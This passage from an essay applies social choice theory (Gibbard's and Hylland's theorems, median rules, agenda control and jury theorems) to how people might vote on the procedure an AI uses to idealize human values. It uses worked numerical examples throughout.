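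Suppose participant 5's clue points to S. Their vote matters only if the other four all vote for G. If those four are honest, there are then four clues for G and one for S, and the probability that G is right is

(0.6⁴ × 0.4) / (0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.4⁴ × 0.6) ≈ 0.77.

Participant 5 should therefore vote for G, against their own clue. A rule that is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense no longer gets people to report honestly what they have found out.

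The random ballot does better in this respect. Participant 5 learns nothing from the draw about the other participants' clues, so they can do no better than name the procedure that looks right to them. But the random ballot uses only one person's clue, so it is right 60% of the time, whereas an honest majority vote among the five is right about 68% of the time. In this example, majority voting also gives people no reason to lie if they expect the others to be honest, because a vote is decisive only when the other four split two against two, and then their clues cancel out.

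How serious this is depends on why participants disagree. If participants 1 and 3 disagree only because they have read different things, each should change their mind on seeing the other's ballot, and a lottery between their favourites ignores that evidence. If they still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, the ballots give them no new information, and Gibbard's assumption is reasonable.

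The other problem arises if the AI treats the ballots as information about what people value. A ballot then affects what each procedure produces as well as which procedure wins, and even the random ballot can reward lying. If participant 5 names S instead of G, they lose 0.5 when the draw picks their ballot, which happens one time in five. Suppose the false ballot would also shift the AI's picture of human values in participant 5's favour, so that whenever the draw picks somebody else, the outcome is better for participant 5 by an amount d. Lying pays if

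0.8 × d > 0.2 × 0.5,

which means that d is more than 0.125. In a consultation with a million participants, the chance of being drawn is so small that lying would pay if d were above about half a millionth. One ballot among a million might shift the AI's picture by even less than that, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. The designers can avoid the question by keeping the ballots out of the material from which the AI extrapolates.

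### Reporting utilities as well as rankings

A ranking doesn't show how good a compromise is, so the designers could ask participants for their utilities instead, such as 1 for S, 0.8 for G and 0 for F. They would then know that G is nearly as good as a first choice for most people.

A natural use of this information is to look for a procedure that everyone would rather have for certain than the random ballot's lottery. If there is one, the designers adopt it; otherwise, they use the random ballot. Nobody seems to have a reason to lie, since each participant can block any compromise that is worse for them than the lottery.

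But participants can still gain by lying. Suppose participant 2 in the five-person example now values G at only 0.45, and nothing else changes. With honest reports, the random ballot gives S probability 0.4, G 0.2 and F 0.4. That lottery is worth 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.49 to participant 2, who therefore blocks G. Participant 1 values G at 0.8 and the lottery at only 0.56, and so wants participant 2 to accept G. Participant 1 therefore pretends to favor F, reporting 1 for F, 0.8 for G and 0 for S. The random ballot would now give S 0.2, G 0.2 and F 0.6. That lottery is worth only 0.29 to participant 2, who therefore accepts G.

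| Participant | Value of G for certain | Value of the lottery, honest reports | Value of the lottery after participant 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Everyone now appears to prefer G, the designers adopt it, and participant 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.56.

Hylland's unpublished 1980 theorem shows that no cleverer design would fix this. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) states it for rules that take everyone's utilities and produce a lottery over at least three options. Each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1, and each voter has a single favourite. *Such a rule is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship.* A rule that gives voters no reason to misreport their utilities and respects a unanimous first choice can therefore use only each voter's favourite,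 even though it receives all their utilities.

The loss can be very large. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people and 1,001 options. Each person has a different favourite, and the one remaining option is everyone's second choice. A random dictatorship never selects that option, even if all 1,000 people value it at 0.99.

Hylland's theorem is harder to prove than Gibbard's. Gibbard's proof could rely on swapping two options on a ballot, which changes only those two options' probabilities. When ballots contain utilities, a small change to one number could change the probability of every option. The proof by Dutta and colleagues begins with two participants. Suppose participant 1's favourite is S, participant 3's favourite is F, and participant 3 values S at just under 1. Participant 3 could guarantee S by naming it as their favourite, since the choice would then be unanimous. Reporting honestly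 must be worth at least as much to them as getting S for certain, so nearly all the probability must go to F and S. How much goes to each can't depend on what participant 1 says about the other options, because participant 1 would then report whatever gave S the larger share. Further steps are meant to show that the two participants' shares are the same for every pair of favourites, and that no third option ever gets any probability. The argument then extends to more participants by treating two of them as one.

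One of those further steps is faulty because it exchanges the order of two limits without justification. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) report the mistake, which John Hegeman found, in an erratum under the same title. They could repair the step only by adding an assumption, for example that an option everyone likes least must get zero probability. They did not know whether any such assumption was necessary.

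The theorem doesn't depend on this proof. The 2007 article describes two different proofs, one by Hylland and one by Shasikanta Nandeibam. Both show that each group of voters has a fixed amount of power, which is the probability that its shared favourite gets when everyone else has the same other favourite. When two separate groups join together, their power adds up, so a group's power is the sum of its members' power.

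Hylland and Nandeibam also allow voters to have several favourites, which matters for procedures because a participant may expect two of them to lead to the same thing. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are then weak random dictatorships, in which each person still has a fixed share of the probability but that share may be divided among their tied favourites. Dutta and colleagues warn that not every way of dividing it is strategyproof. Suppose participant 5 ties G with F, and the rule gives participant 5's share to whichever of the two is named by more of the other participants. Participant 1 might then name G instead of S. Participant 1 would lose only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 by doing this, and would gain 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it moves participant 5's share from F to G.

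### Where reported utilities can help

Hylland's theorem relies on voters who value their second choice almost as highly as their first. Dutta and colleagues instead assume that any two options a voter values differently are at least η apart, and give an example of a rule for two voters and three options. If the voters have different favourites and both value the third option, a compromise, at 0.5 or more, the rule gives the compromise a small fixed probability and divides the rest equally between the favourites. The rule is strategyproof as long as the compromise gets no more than η/(1 + η).

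Suppose the two voters are participants 1 and 3, who both value G at 0.8, and nobody can value a second choice more highly than that. Then η is 0.2 and G can have a probability of up to 1/6. If G gets 1/6 and S and F split the remaining 5/6 equally, the lottery is worth 5/12 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.55 to each voter, compared with 0.5 under the random ballot. If η is 0.01 instead, the limit for G falls to about 1%. Dutta and colleagues also prove that if a series of unanimous and strategyproof rules is designed for smaller and smaller values of η, and their lotteries converge, they converge to those of a random dictatorship. Lederer (2025) similarly finds that if voters are close to indifferent between their top two options, no rule that satisfies ex post Pareto and is strategyproof for them can be much more decisive than the random ballot.

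Designers of a consultation on procedures would struggle to justify assuming a gap between the procedures' expected utilities. Even if a participant's utilities for the outcomes were far apart, the participant could think S and G almost equally likely to bring about the best one, so the two procedures would have almost the same expected utility.

If a rule doesn't have to satisfy unanimity, it can use reported utilities without giving participants a reason to lie. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with one voter, which we can adapt to participant 1. The rule chooses between two lotteries. One gives S and G a probability of ¼ each and F ½, and the other gives G ¾ and F ¼. If participant 1 values G at g, the lotteries are worth ¼ + ¼g and ¾g, so the second is better when g is above ½. The rule uses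 the g reported on the ballot to choose the better lottery, so participant 1 gains nothing by lying. But it never gives S a probability above ¼, even if S is everyone's favourite.

This rule jumps from one lottery to the other as g passes ½, but a strategyproof rule can also respond to g without jumping. Ehlers and colleagues show that if the probabilities change continuously as a voter's utilities change within the same ranking, a strategyproof rule must ignore the overall size of the utilities, though it may still use relative utilities such as g. Under a stronger condition, uniform continuity, the rule can use only the ranking. This is because the probabilities must then approach a single lottery as all of a voter's utilities shrink towards zero. Since shrinking the utilities in proportion doesn't change the result, every set of utilities with the same ranking must produce that lottery.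 Neither result assumes unanimity, and both hold even if voters can have only certain rankings.

### Reporting values and predictions separately

A participant's ranking of procedures mixes values with predictions, so the designers might ask for the two separately. They could then see that participants 1 and 3 both want the feud to end and disagree only about how to end it.

Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, studies ballots of this kind. The voters don't know which of several states of the world is the true one. Each voter reports a value for every outcome and a probability for every state, and the rule selects a plan that specifies an outcome for each state. In Bahel's example, ten friends are planning a reunion and don't know what the weather will be. One possible plan is to go to the amusement park if it is cloudy, go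 to the beach if it is sunny, and play volleyball indoors otherwise.

An idealization procedure fits this description. Suppose the unknown state is whether long solitude makes people gentler or harsher. S might lead the AI to broker peace between the families if solitude makes people gentler, and to help with revenge if it makes them harsher. G might lead to a trial in either case, and F to revenge in either case.

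The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover Bahel's voters, because they can't hold every ranking of plans. For instance, someone who prefers "peace if gentler, trial if harsher" to a trial in both cases must like peace better than a trial, so they must also prefer peace in both cases to "trial if gentler, peace if harsher". This restriction allows better rules, but none with all the properties the designers want. Bahel credits an earlier paper with Yves Sprumont for the proof that no rule of this kind is strategyproof, unanimous and anonymous, which means treating all voters alike. The rules that Bahel and Sprumont found strategyproof give particular people control over particular states, so they are not anonymous.

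The random ballot is anonymous, strategyproof and unanimous, but it is not a counterexample, because it uses a draw with probabilities that everybody knows. Bahel's rules pick one plan with certainty, and the uncertainty is about the state of the world.

Bahel then weakens unanimity. The rule must adopt everyone's favourite plan only if that plan is made up of outcomes that the rule sometimes selects in the states concerned. Every anonymous and strategyproof rule that meets this weaker condition has at most two possible outcomes in each state, across all possible ballots. This is because voters may be almost certain that one state is the true one, and for them choosing a plan comes down to choosing an outcome in that state. If three outcomes were possible there, the rule would treat their ballots as a deterministic vote among three options, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem one person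 would always decide, which anonymity rules out.

Within these limits, a rule can use people's beliefs without giving them a reason to lie. In one of Bahel's examples, friends choose between films and volleyball for rain, snow and wind. If two or more want films, they watch films whatever the weather, and if nobody does, they play volleyball whatever the weather. If exactly one person wants films, that person names the weather they think most likely, and the group watches films in that weather and plays volleyball otherwise. That person does best by answering honestly. The rule is anonymous because anyone could turn out to be the one who wants films. But it cannot choose bowling, even if all ten friends would prefer it.

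Bahel's model lets the voters combine outcomes and states freely. Two states and three outcomes make nine possible plans, and a menu of S, G and F contains only three of them. The difference matters for two reasons. With a free choice, a participant's favourite plan is simply their favourite outcome in every state. Someone who wants revenge would ask for revenge whether solitude makes people gentler or harsher, and the consultation would end up recording the present values that idealization was supposed to improve. A short menu prevents this, because participants can get only what some procedure would produce. (Bahel notes that the analysis can extend to incomplete sets of plans if they contain a suitable smaller set with free combinations.)

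A short menu also allows the rankings that a free choice excludes. If participants are unsure enough about how each procedure works, they can hold any ranking of S, G and F and any utility scale, as the derivation at the start showed. Hylland's theorem then covers rules that choose among the three by lottery, even if participants report values and predictions separately. Suppose that, for each utility scale, participants could submit only one combination of values and predictions that produces it. A strategyproof and unanimous rule would then have to be a random dictatorship with fixed shares. If the combination for one scale is replaced with another that produces the same scale, the rule must still be a random dictatorship, and its shares must stay the same because the ballots for all the other scales haven't changed. The extra detail on the ballot therefore has no effect on the result,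 though it could still help the designers in other ways, for example by showing which disagreements are about facts.

### A precedent in votes about voting rules

Economists have studied another case in which people rank methods by what the methods produce. A society choosing among alternatives may also have to choose its voting rule. If people care only about the result, they will rank the available rules by the alternative each would select. Semih Koray used this idea in 2000 to define a test of consistency, calling a rule self-selective if it would choose itself in a vote among rules.

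*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example in which the Borda count fails the test. With five alternatives, the Borda count awards 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second and so on down to 0. Two voters rank the alternatives a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Alternative b wins with 9 points, and a comes second with 8. The three voters then use the Borda count to choose between keeping it and letting the first voter decide everything. The first voter would choose a, which two of the three prefer to b. With only two candidates the Borda count is a majority vote, so the first voter's dictatorship wins.

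Koray's theorem is that *a neutral and unanimous rule is dictatorial if it selects itself whatever the voters' preferences and whatever other rules it competes with*. A neutral rule treats all alternatives alike. A dictatorship always selects itself, since the dictator prefers the rule that gives them what they want.

Koray's theorem assumes that everyone's preferences are known, so it is about consistency rather than honesty. It also assumes that voters know exactly what each rule would select. They therefore rank the rules by the alternatives those rules select, and they are indifferent between rules that select the same one. Participants who can only predict what a procedure would do have much more freedom in how they rank procedures. Koray's work is a precedent for deriving rankings of methods from their results, but it doesn't establish anything about idealization procedures.

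Koray and Slinko thought the original test too severe, because a rule had to beat even rivals too ridiculous for any society to consider. If a constitution allows only rules that satisfy ex post Pareto, and there are at least three voters, one further kind of rule passes. It names a fixed person and selects that person's least favorite among the alternatives that ex post Pareto permits. Koray and Slinko point out that this gives nobody an unfair advantage. But it would be useless for getting honest ballots. If participant 5 were the named person in the original example, an honest ranking of G, S, F would produce F, and reversing it would produce G.

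In work by Nicolas Houy, voters judge rules by their intrinsic merits and ignore the immediate results. Such a voter might object to dictatorship even as the dictator. Some participants may similarly object to working out anyone's values in imagined isolation, however good the outcome. The designers can count such an objection as part of what S is worth to that participant. Gibbard's theorem still applies to the consultation, because it already allows for every ranking and every utility scale.

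## Deciding which procedures go on the ballot

Gibbard's theorem starts from a fixed list of options. In a consultation, somebody has to write that list, and what they include affects whether getting honest ballots requires a lottery and what the lottery decides.

### Two procedures

If the ballot has only two procedures, the designers can hold a majority vote, which is strategyproof for two options. In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) follow Kenneth May's 1952 analysis in treating a majority vote as the right way to compare two options. Majority vote is duple in Gibbard's sense and needs chance only to break a tie.

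But whoever picks the two procedures has a lot of power. In the five-person example, G would beat either S or F, but designers who favour S can leave G off the ballot. Everyone then votes honestly between S and F, and S wins.

The designers have a similar power if they make a single proposal and participants choose between it and what happens if it fails. Suppose the designers want people to reflect for as long as possible, and three of the five participants rank the possible lengths of reflection, from best to worst, as 10 years, 1 year, 100 years, none, 1,000 years. If rejecting the proposal means no reflection, the designers can propose 100 years and win. If rejecting it means 1 year, the most they can get is 10 years.

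Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse this kind of take-it-or-leave-it vote on public spending. They consider an official who wants to spend as much as possible, and show that when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal budget, lowering it never reduces the largest budget the official can get approved and may increase it. In Oregon, one of their examples, a school district needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit of roughly its 1916 spending plus 6% a year, so school officials could not choose their own fallback. The designers of an AI consultation might choose both the proposal and the fallback.

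Participants may be in an even weaker position if they are unsure what the procedures would do. Lupia (1992) found conditions under which any uncertainty among voters lets a sole agenda setter make them choose between the status quo and the setter's own favourite. The winner may not be the option that fully informed voters would choose.

Holding a series of two-way votes doesn't solve the problem. More than two procedures could then win overall, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, unless one person always decides the result, somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Whoever proposes the next vote may also gain power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four options, here called W, X, Y and Z.

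| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Agenda setter | W, X, Y, Z |
| Voter 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| Voter 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| Voter 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

Z is in force at the start, and there are three rounds. In each round the setter proposes an option, and the three voters choose by majority between it and the one in force. The setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and each proposal passes. The voters foresee all this. If they rejected Y in the first round, the setter would propose Y again in the second and X in the third, and they would end up with X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. The result is W, although all three voters prefer Z, the original option.

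Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets their favourite if and only if every other option has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. This condition fails in the five-person example if the setter's favourite is S or F, because no majority prefers anything to G. If G is in force, the setter can't replace it. But if F is in force and the setter's favourite is S, the setter can propose S and never mention G.

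The designers could give up their power over the ballot by drawing the two procedures by lot from a longer list. This method, the random pair vote, can choose a procedure that everyone ranks below another. If the designers let participants nominate the two procedures instead, the nominations become part of the voting rule, and the rule again has three or more possible results.

### Menus that name people

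CEV, as Arbital describes it, extrapolates all existing humans. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a forum post about whom CEV should extrapolate, considers extrapolating only one person and applying the result to everybody, but rejects this because that person might be a psychopath. A consultation could still choose to extrapolate only one person if its ballot included options such as "extrapolate participant 1 alone".

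Suppose the menu has one entry of this kind for each of the five participants, along with G. Each participant values their own entry at 1, G at 0.9 and everybody else's entry at 0. If everyone votes honestly, each participant names their own entry. The random ballot gives each of them a one-in-five chance of having their own values rule everyone, which is worth 0.2 to them. It never selects G, which is worth 0.9 to all of them. With 1,000 participants, the lottery would be worth 0.001 to each. The 1,000-person example by Dutta and colleagues follows the same pattern.

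Not everybody would name themselves. Someone might trust a religious teacher's judgment more than their own, and someone who expects all extrapolated people to agree would have no reason to care whose name they chose. But even a few self-nominations create some chance that the random ballot will make the AI follow one person's values. If the menu contains only S, G and F, the person whose ballot is drawn still decides alone, but they decide how the AI will idealize everyone's values.

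The designers can fix this by changing the menu. If they removed the five names in this example, only G would be left and everyone would get 0.9. Fixing it with a different voting rule would mean giving up honest ballots or respect for a unanimous first choice, because the theorem also covers menus that include names.

The designers could test each procedure by asking whether the outcome would stay the same if two people exchanged everything about themselves except their names. "Extrapolate participant 1 alone" fails this test. "Extrapolate everyone, and count people with a theology degree ten times" passes, even though it favours theology graduates, so the designers should also require the procedure to give everyone equal weight. Even then, participants will prefer some procedures because of the outcomes they expect. In Yudkowsky's example, al-Qaeda programmers favour a procedure that treats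 everyone alike because they expect it to lead everyone to Islam.

### Procedures along a line

Suppose the menu offers 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 years of solitary reflection. A participant's ranking is single-peaked if, on each side of their favourite, they prefer nearer lengths to farther ones. Someone whose favourite is 10 years must then rank 1 above 0 and 100 above 1,000, but can rank 1 and 100 in either order. When the options are ordered by length, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked. Gibbard's theorem assumes that all 120 can occur, so it doesn't apply if the designers can be sure that every participant's ranking is one of these 16.

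The designers can then use the median rule, which puts the participants' favourites in order and adopts the middle one. If the five favourites are 0, 1, 10, 100 and 100, the result is 10 years. The participant who wants 0 can't pull the result down, because their answer is already below the middle. If they answered 100 instead, the result would rise to 100, which they like less than 10. The same reasoning applies to everyone on either side of the middle, and the participant in the middle already has their favourite, so the rule is strategyproof. It also needs no lottery. The random ballot would give 10 years only a one-in-five chance, although 10 years would beat every other length in a two-way majority vote.

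The median is one of a family of rules. Elkind and colleagues state a theorem that the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. Suppose there are n participants, whose rankings are all single-peaked on a known line. *A rule without chance is strategyproof, satisfies ex post Pareto and treats all participants alike exactly when it adds n − 1 fixed votes to the participants' favourites and takes the median of them all.* With five participants there are four fixed votes:

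- Two at 0 and two at 1,000 cancel out and leave the ordinary median, which is 10 years here.
- Three at 0 and one at 1,000 give 1 year, the longest reflection that at least four of the five want to reach.
- Four at 0 give the shortest reflection that anyone asks for, which is 0 here.

Designers who worry about too much reflection could use the fixed votes to require broad agreement before extending it. They would have to set them before seeing the ballots.

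The original menu can also be arranged in a line, with G between S and F. All five rankings in the example are single-peaked on that line. The favourites are S, S, G, F and F, so the median is G, the compromise that plurality voting and the random ballot failed to deliver.

### When the peaks fail

Participants judge lengths of reflection by the outcomes they expect. Suppose the outcomes also lie on a line, from all-out revenge to complete forgiveness, and a participant has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. If the participant expects each extra period of reflection to move the outcome further towards forgiveness, their ranking of the lengths will be single-peaked too. This holds even if participants disagree about how fast the outcome moves.

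But the outcome might not keep moving in one direction as the years increase. A man who wants revenge on the Capulets might forgive them after 10 years alone, but after 100 he might have developed an elaborate philosophy of vengeance. Anyone who expects this and wants peace could rank 1,000 years above 100, hoping he would eventually see that his philosophy was mistaken.

Uncertainty can also create a second peak. Suppose participant 1 thinks people either settle their values quickly and then drift into strange ideas, or need centuries to make any progress. Participant 1 gives each possibility a probability of one half.

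| Years of reflection | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if people settle quickly | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value if they need centuries | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected utility | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Each possibility gives a single peak, but the average has peaks at 1 year and at 1,000. If the other participants' favourites are 0, 10, 1,000 and 1,000, an honest answer of 1 year makes the median 10, which gives participant 1 an expected utility of 0.25. Falsely answering 1,000 makes the median 1,000 and doubles their expected utility to 0.5, so the median rule is no longer strategyproof. Refusing ballots that are not single-peaked wouldn't help, because participant 1 can submit a false single-peaked ballot with 1,000 years at the top.

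Designers can partly check for this problem by looking at participants' last choices. If all rankings are single-peaked on a line, only the two ends of the line can be anyone's last choice. So if even one honest participant ranks 10 years last, the rankings are not all single-peaked on the line from 0 to 1,000 years. If S, G and F are each somebody's last choice, no ordering of the three makes all the rankings single-peaked. Passing the check proves little, though. Participant 1 in the table, for example, passes because they rank 0 years last.

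Some participants might think half-finished reflection is the worst option and prefer either none or a great deal. Elkind and colleagues report that if everyone has a low point and likes options more the further they are from it in either direction, every strategyproof rule without chance has at most two possible results, the two ends of the line, so the designers would again have a two-item menu. If some participants have peaks and others have low points, the rules in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) use the reported peaks to narrow the choice to at most two options, then decide between them.

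Designers could also hope that some procedure always beats every other in two-way majority votes. Choosing that procedure is strategyproof if one exists whatever people report. If the rule picks a and a participant prefers b, the majority that prefers a to b doesn't include that participant, so they can't make b win by lying. But the guarantee could fail in the five-person example. If participant 1 reported S, F, G instead of S, G, F, then F would beat G, G would beat S, and S would beat F. If the designers handled such cycles by drawing one of the three at random, the draw would be worth (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6 to participant 1, who would do better to be honest and get G, worth 0.8. If participant 1 valued G at only 0.4, the draw would be worth about 0.47, and participant 1 would gain by creating the cycle.

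A rule that uses chance can't do much better if the designers want it to allow compromise. Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2016), in *A characterization of single-peaked preferences via random social choice functions*, consider voters split into two nearly equal groups with different first choices and the same second choice. They require the rule to give that second choice some chance of winning, which a random dictatorship never does. The rule must also be strategyproof and unanimous, and depend only on each voter's first choice. If the possible rankings are varied enough, such a rule exists only if the rankings are single-peaked.

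Their definition allows the options to form a tree as well as a line. For example, G could be the hub, with S, F and a fourth procedure each on its own branch. Every path from one branch to another passes through G, so everyone ranks G first or second. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (2026) finds a similar limit for extreme rules, a family of rules on a tree that don't use chance. For any tree, all the extreme rules are strategyproof only if the rankings are single-peaked on that tree.

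### Procedures with the same expected outcome

A participant who expects two procedures to have the same outcome may want to rank them equally, but the 1977 theorem fails if ballots can contain ties. In Gibbard's counterexample, a fixed dictator gets their first choice, and if several options tie for first, a "prime henchman" chooses among them. Neither the dictator nor the henchman can gain by lying. The rule is not unilateral, because the henchman's ballot sometimes matters. It can't contain a duple part either, because whichever two options that part chose between, neither could win when the dictator ranks a third option first.

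Letting people report ties does little to avoid the theorem. Gibbard points out that whenever nobody reports a tie, any strategyproof rule must still give the same result as some fixed mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

The random version of his example is random serial dictatorship. The organizers draw the participants in a random order. The first keeps all their favourites and discards the rest, the second keeps their favourites among those that remain, and so on. If participant 1 comes first and ranks S and G equally, both above F, and participant 3 comes next, the result is G. Participant 1 still gets a favourite, and participant 3 avoids their last choice. The rule is strategyproof, satisfies ex post Pareto and matches the random ballot when everyone has a single favourite.

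Its lotteries can still be worse for everyone than another lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong give an example with four people and four options in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C (tied) | B | D | |
| 2 | B and D (tied) | A | C | |
| 3 | A | D | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A | D |

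The result is C if person 1 comes first and person 4 second, and D if person 2 comes first and person 3 second. Over all the possible orders, A and B each have a probability of 5/12, and C and D each have 1/12. All four people would prefer an even chance of A or B. Person 1, for example, likes A as much as C and prefers B to D.

The three researchers prove that no other way of handling ties avoids the problem. *With at least four people and four options, no rule that matches the random ballot when everyone has a single favourite can treat all people alike, treat all options alike, be strategyproof, and never choose a lottery when another would leave someone better off and nobody worse off, whatever their utilities.* The result holds even if a strategyproof rule only has to prevent lies that would benefit the liar on every utility scale that fits their ranking.

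The last step of the proof shows where the conflict comes from. Persons 1, 2 and 3 have C, B and A as their single favourites, and person 4 ranks the options B, C, A, D. The random ballot gives A a probability of 1/4, B 1/2 and C 1/4. If person 4 pretended to rank B and C equally, the other requirements would force the rule to give B and C a probability of 1/2 each. Person 4 would gain because A's probability of 1/4 would move to C, which they prefer to A.

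A menu of just S, G and F is too short for this theorem to apply. Designers with longer menus could merge procedures that everyone expects to have the same outcome, but participants may disagree about which ones those are. Designers could also forbid ties and let each participant rank procedures they consider equally good in any order. Under the random ballot, an honest participant loses nothing by this, but their arbitrary choice may make others worse off.

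Near-duplicates can also give the designers some influence over the result. Suppose they add a second version of S to the menu, and all five participants rank the two versions next to each other. Under the random ballot, the two versions together still have a 0.4 chance of winning, because the second brings no new supporters. The random pair vote now has six possible pairs instead of three. G wins three of them and a version of S wins the other three, so the chance that some version of S wins rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

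### Letting each person choose for themselves

Participants might not need to agree on a procedure. Each could choose the procedure the AI applies to their own values, so participant 1 would get S and participant 3 would get F. If a person's idealized values guided only their own assistant, they would have no reason to choose any procedure other than the one they trusted most.

An AI that acts for everybody has to combine people's idealized values, which gives people a reason to choose their idealization procedures strategically. Suppose the AI places each person's idealized values on a scale from 0 to 10 and adopts the average. Ann's position is 6 under the procedure she finds faithful and 9 under another. Ben's is 3. If Ann chooses the faithful procedure, the average is (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. If she chooses the other, which misrepresents her values, the average is (9 + 3)/2 = 6, exactly what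 her faithfully idealized self would want.

Ben can do the same. If some procedure puts him at 0, choosing it brings the average back to 4.5. If Ann then finds one that puts her at 10, the average becomes 5, and neither can move it further. The AI now has idealized versions of Ann and Ben that neither of them finds faithful, and it may rely on these versions in later decisions too.

If Ann likes outcomes less the further they are from 6, and Ben likes them less the further they are from 3, then adding a fixed vote and taking the median removes the incentive to choose strategically. Elkind and colleagues describe a version that approximates the average by spreading the fixed votes evenly along the scale. With two people, there is one fixed vote, at 5. The median of 3, 5 and 6 is 5, and it stays at 5 if Ann moves to 9 or Ben moves to 0. Both can choose the procedures they find faithful, and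 the AI ends up at the same point as it would if they had voted strategically under averaging. But this solution needs a single scale, and the outcomes an AI could bring about would usually differ in many ways at once.

Averaging can be strategyproof if people's preferences are linear. If Ann always wanted a higher number, and each extra point mattered equally to her, her ideal would already be 10, so she could not exaggerate it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that with linear preferences over an AI system's effects, averaging people's ideals has the same expected effects as a random dictatorship. Designers could therefore build one model with the average effects instead of drawing a person by lot. The paper also finds that linear preferences allow other strategyproof rules, and that a random dictatorship can fall short of the best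 achievable total welfare by an arbitrarily large factor.

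## Telling participants what each procedure would produce

Participants who rank S, G and F are partly guessing what the AI would do under each procedure. The designers could publish forecasts, but whether they should depends on why participants disagree. If participant 1 wants revenge on the Capulets and participant 3 wants peace, no forecast will make them agree, and a lottery at least gives each of them a chance of getting their way. If both want peace and disagree only about which procedure would bring it, a lottery may let the one who has misjudged the procedures decide.

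### What a single ballot wastes

Suppose 101 people all want peace, exactly one of S and G would bring it, and each person independently has a 0.6 chance of identifying the right one. The random ballot adopts one person's opinion, so it is right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right if at least 51 people are. On average 60.6 people are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9, so the majority is wrong only if the number of people who are right falls about two standard deviations or more below the average. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with 68% in the earlier example with five people.

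With only two procedures to choose from, the designers can hold a majority vote and use the information in every ballot. Adding a third procedure makes it hard to avoid wasting information. Suppose one of S, G and F would bring peace, and each person names the right one with probability 0.6 and each wrong one with probability 0.2. Plurality voting among 101 honest people is then right more than 99.9% of the time, while a ballot drawn at random is right 60% of the time. But plurality voting is not strategyproof, and Gibbard's corollary implies that designers who require strategyproofness and ex post Pareto can use only random dictatorships. Consulting more people would not help, because a ballot drawn at random from 8 billion is also right 60% of the time.

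These figures depend on people forming their opinions independently. If all 101 got their opinion from the same newspaper column, and the column had a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority would also have a 0.6 chance of being right. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, look for the exact conditions under which majorities remain reliable when jurors' information may be related in any way.

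### Whether people with a shared aim vote honestly

The advantage of majorities over individuals is known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Most proofs of it assume that people vote for whatever their own information favours. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this assumption can fail even when everyone wants the same thing. In their model, if everybody votes honestly, at least one person can gain by changing only their own vote, so honest voting by everybody is not a Nash equilibrium.

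Lopsided evidence can cause this under an ordinary majority vote. Suppose five people think S and G equally likely to be the right procedure, and each then finds a private clue. If S is right, each clue points to S with probability 0.9. If G is right, each clue points to G with probability only 0.6. A person whose clue points to S should believe, on that evidence alone, that S is right with probability 0.69. But their vote matters only if the other four split two against two, and two clues for G would be very surprising if S were right. Taking the split into account, the probability that G is right is

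(0.6² × 0.4³) / (0.6² × 0.4³ + 0.9³ × 0.1²) ≈ 0.76.

So this person should vote for G, against their own clue, if they expect the others to be honest.

In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) reached the more hopeful conclusion that whenever honest voting would make the group more reliable than its members, some Nash equilibrium does so too. This is because the members all want the same thing. If one person could gain by departing from the combination of voting strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right, everyone would gain, and that combination would not be the best. The best combination is therefore an equilibrium, and it is at least as good as honest voting.

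In the example, the group is right 84% of the time if all five vote honestly. If one person always votes for G and the other four vote honestly, the group is right 88% of the time, and nobody can improve on this by changing only their own vote. But the five have to know which of them should ignore their clue. If each of them works out that a tie favours G and votes for G, the group will be right only half the time.

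The designers could do better with a rule that adopts G whenever at least two of the five report a clue for it. The group is then right 92% of the time. Nobody who shares the aim has a reason to lie, because the rule already makes the best use of the five clues. But it would be a poor rule for people with different aims, since someone who wanted G could claim to have found a clue for it. So the designers would have to know beforehand that the disagreement was about predictions.

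### Agreement for incompatible reasons

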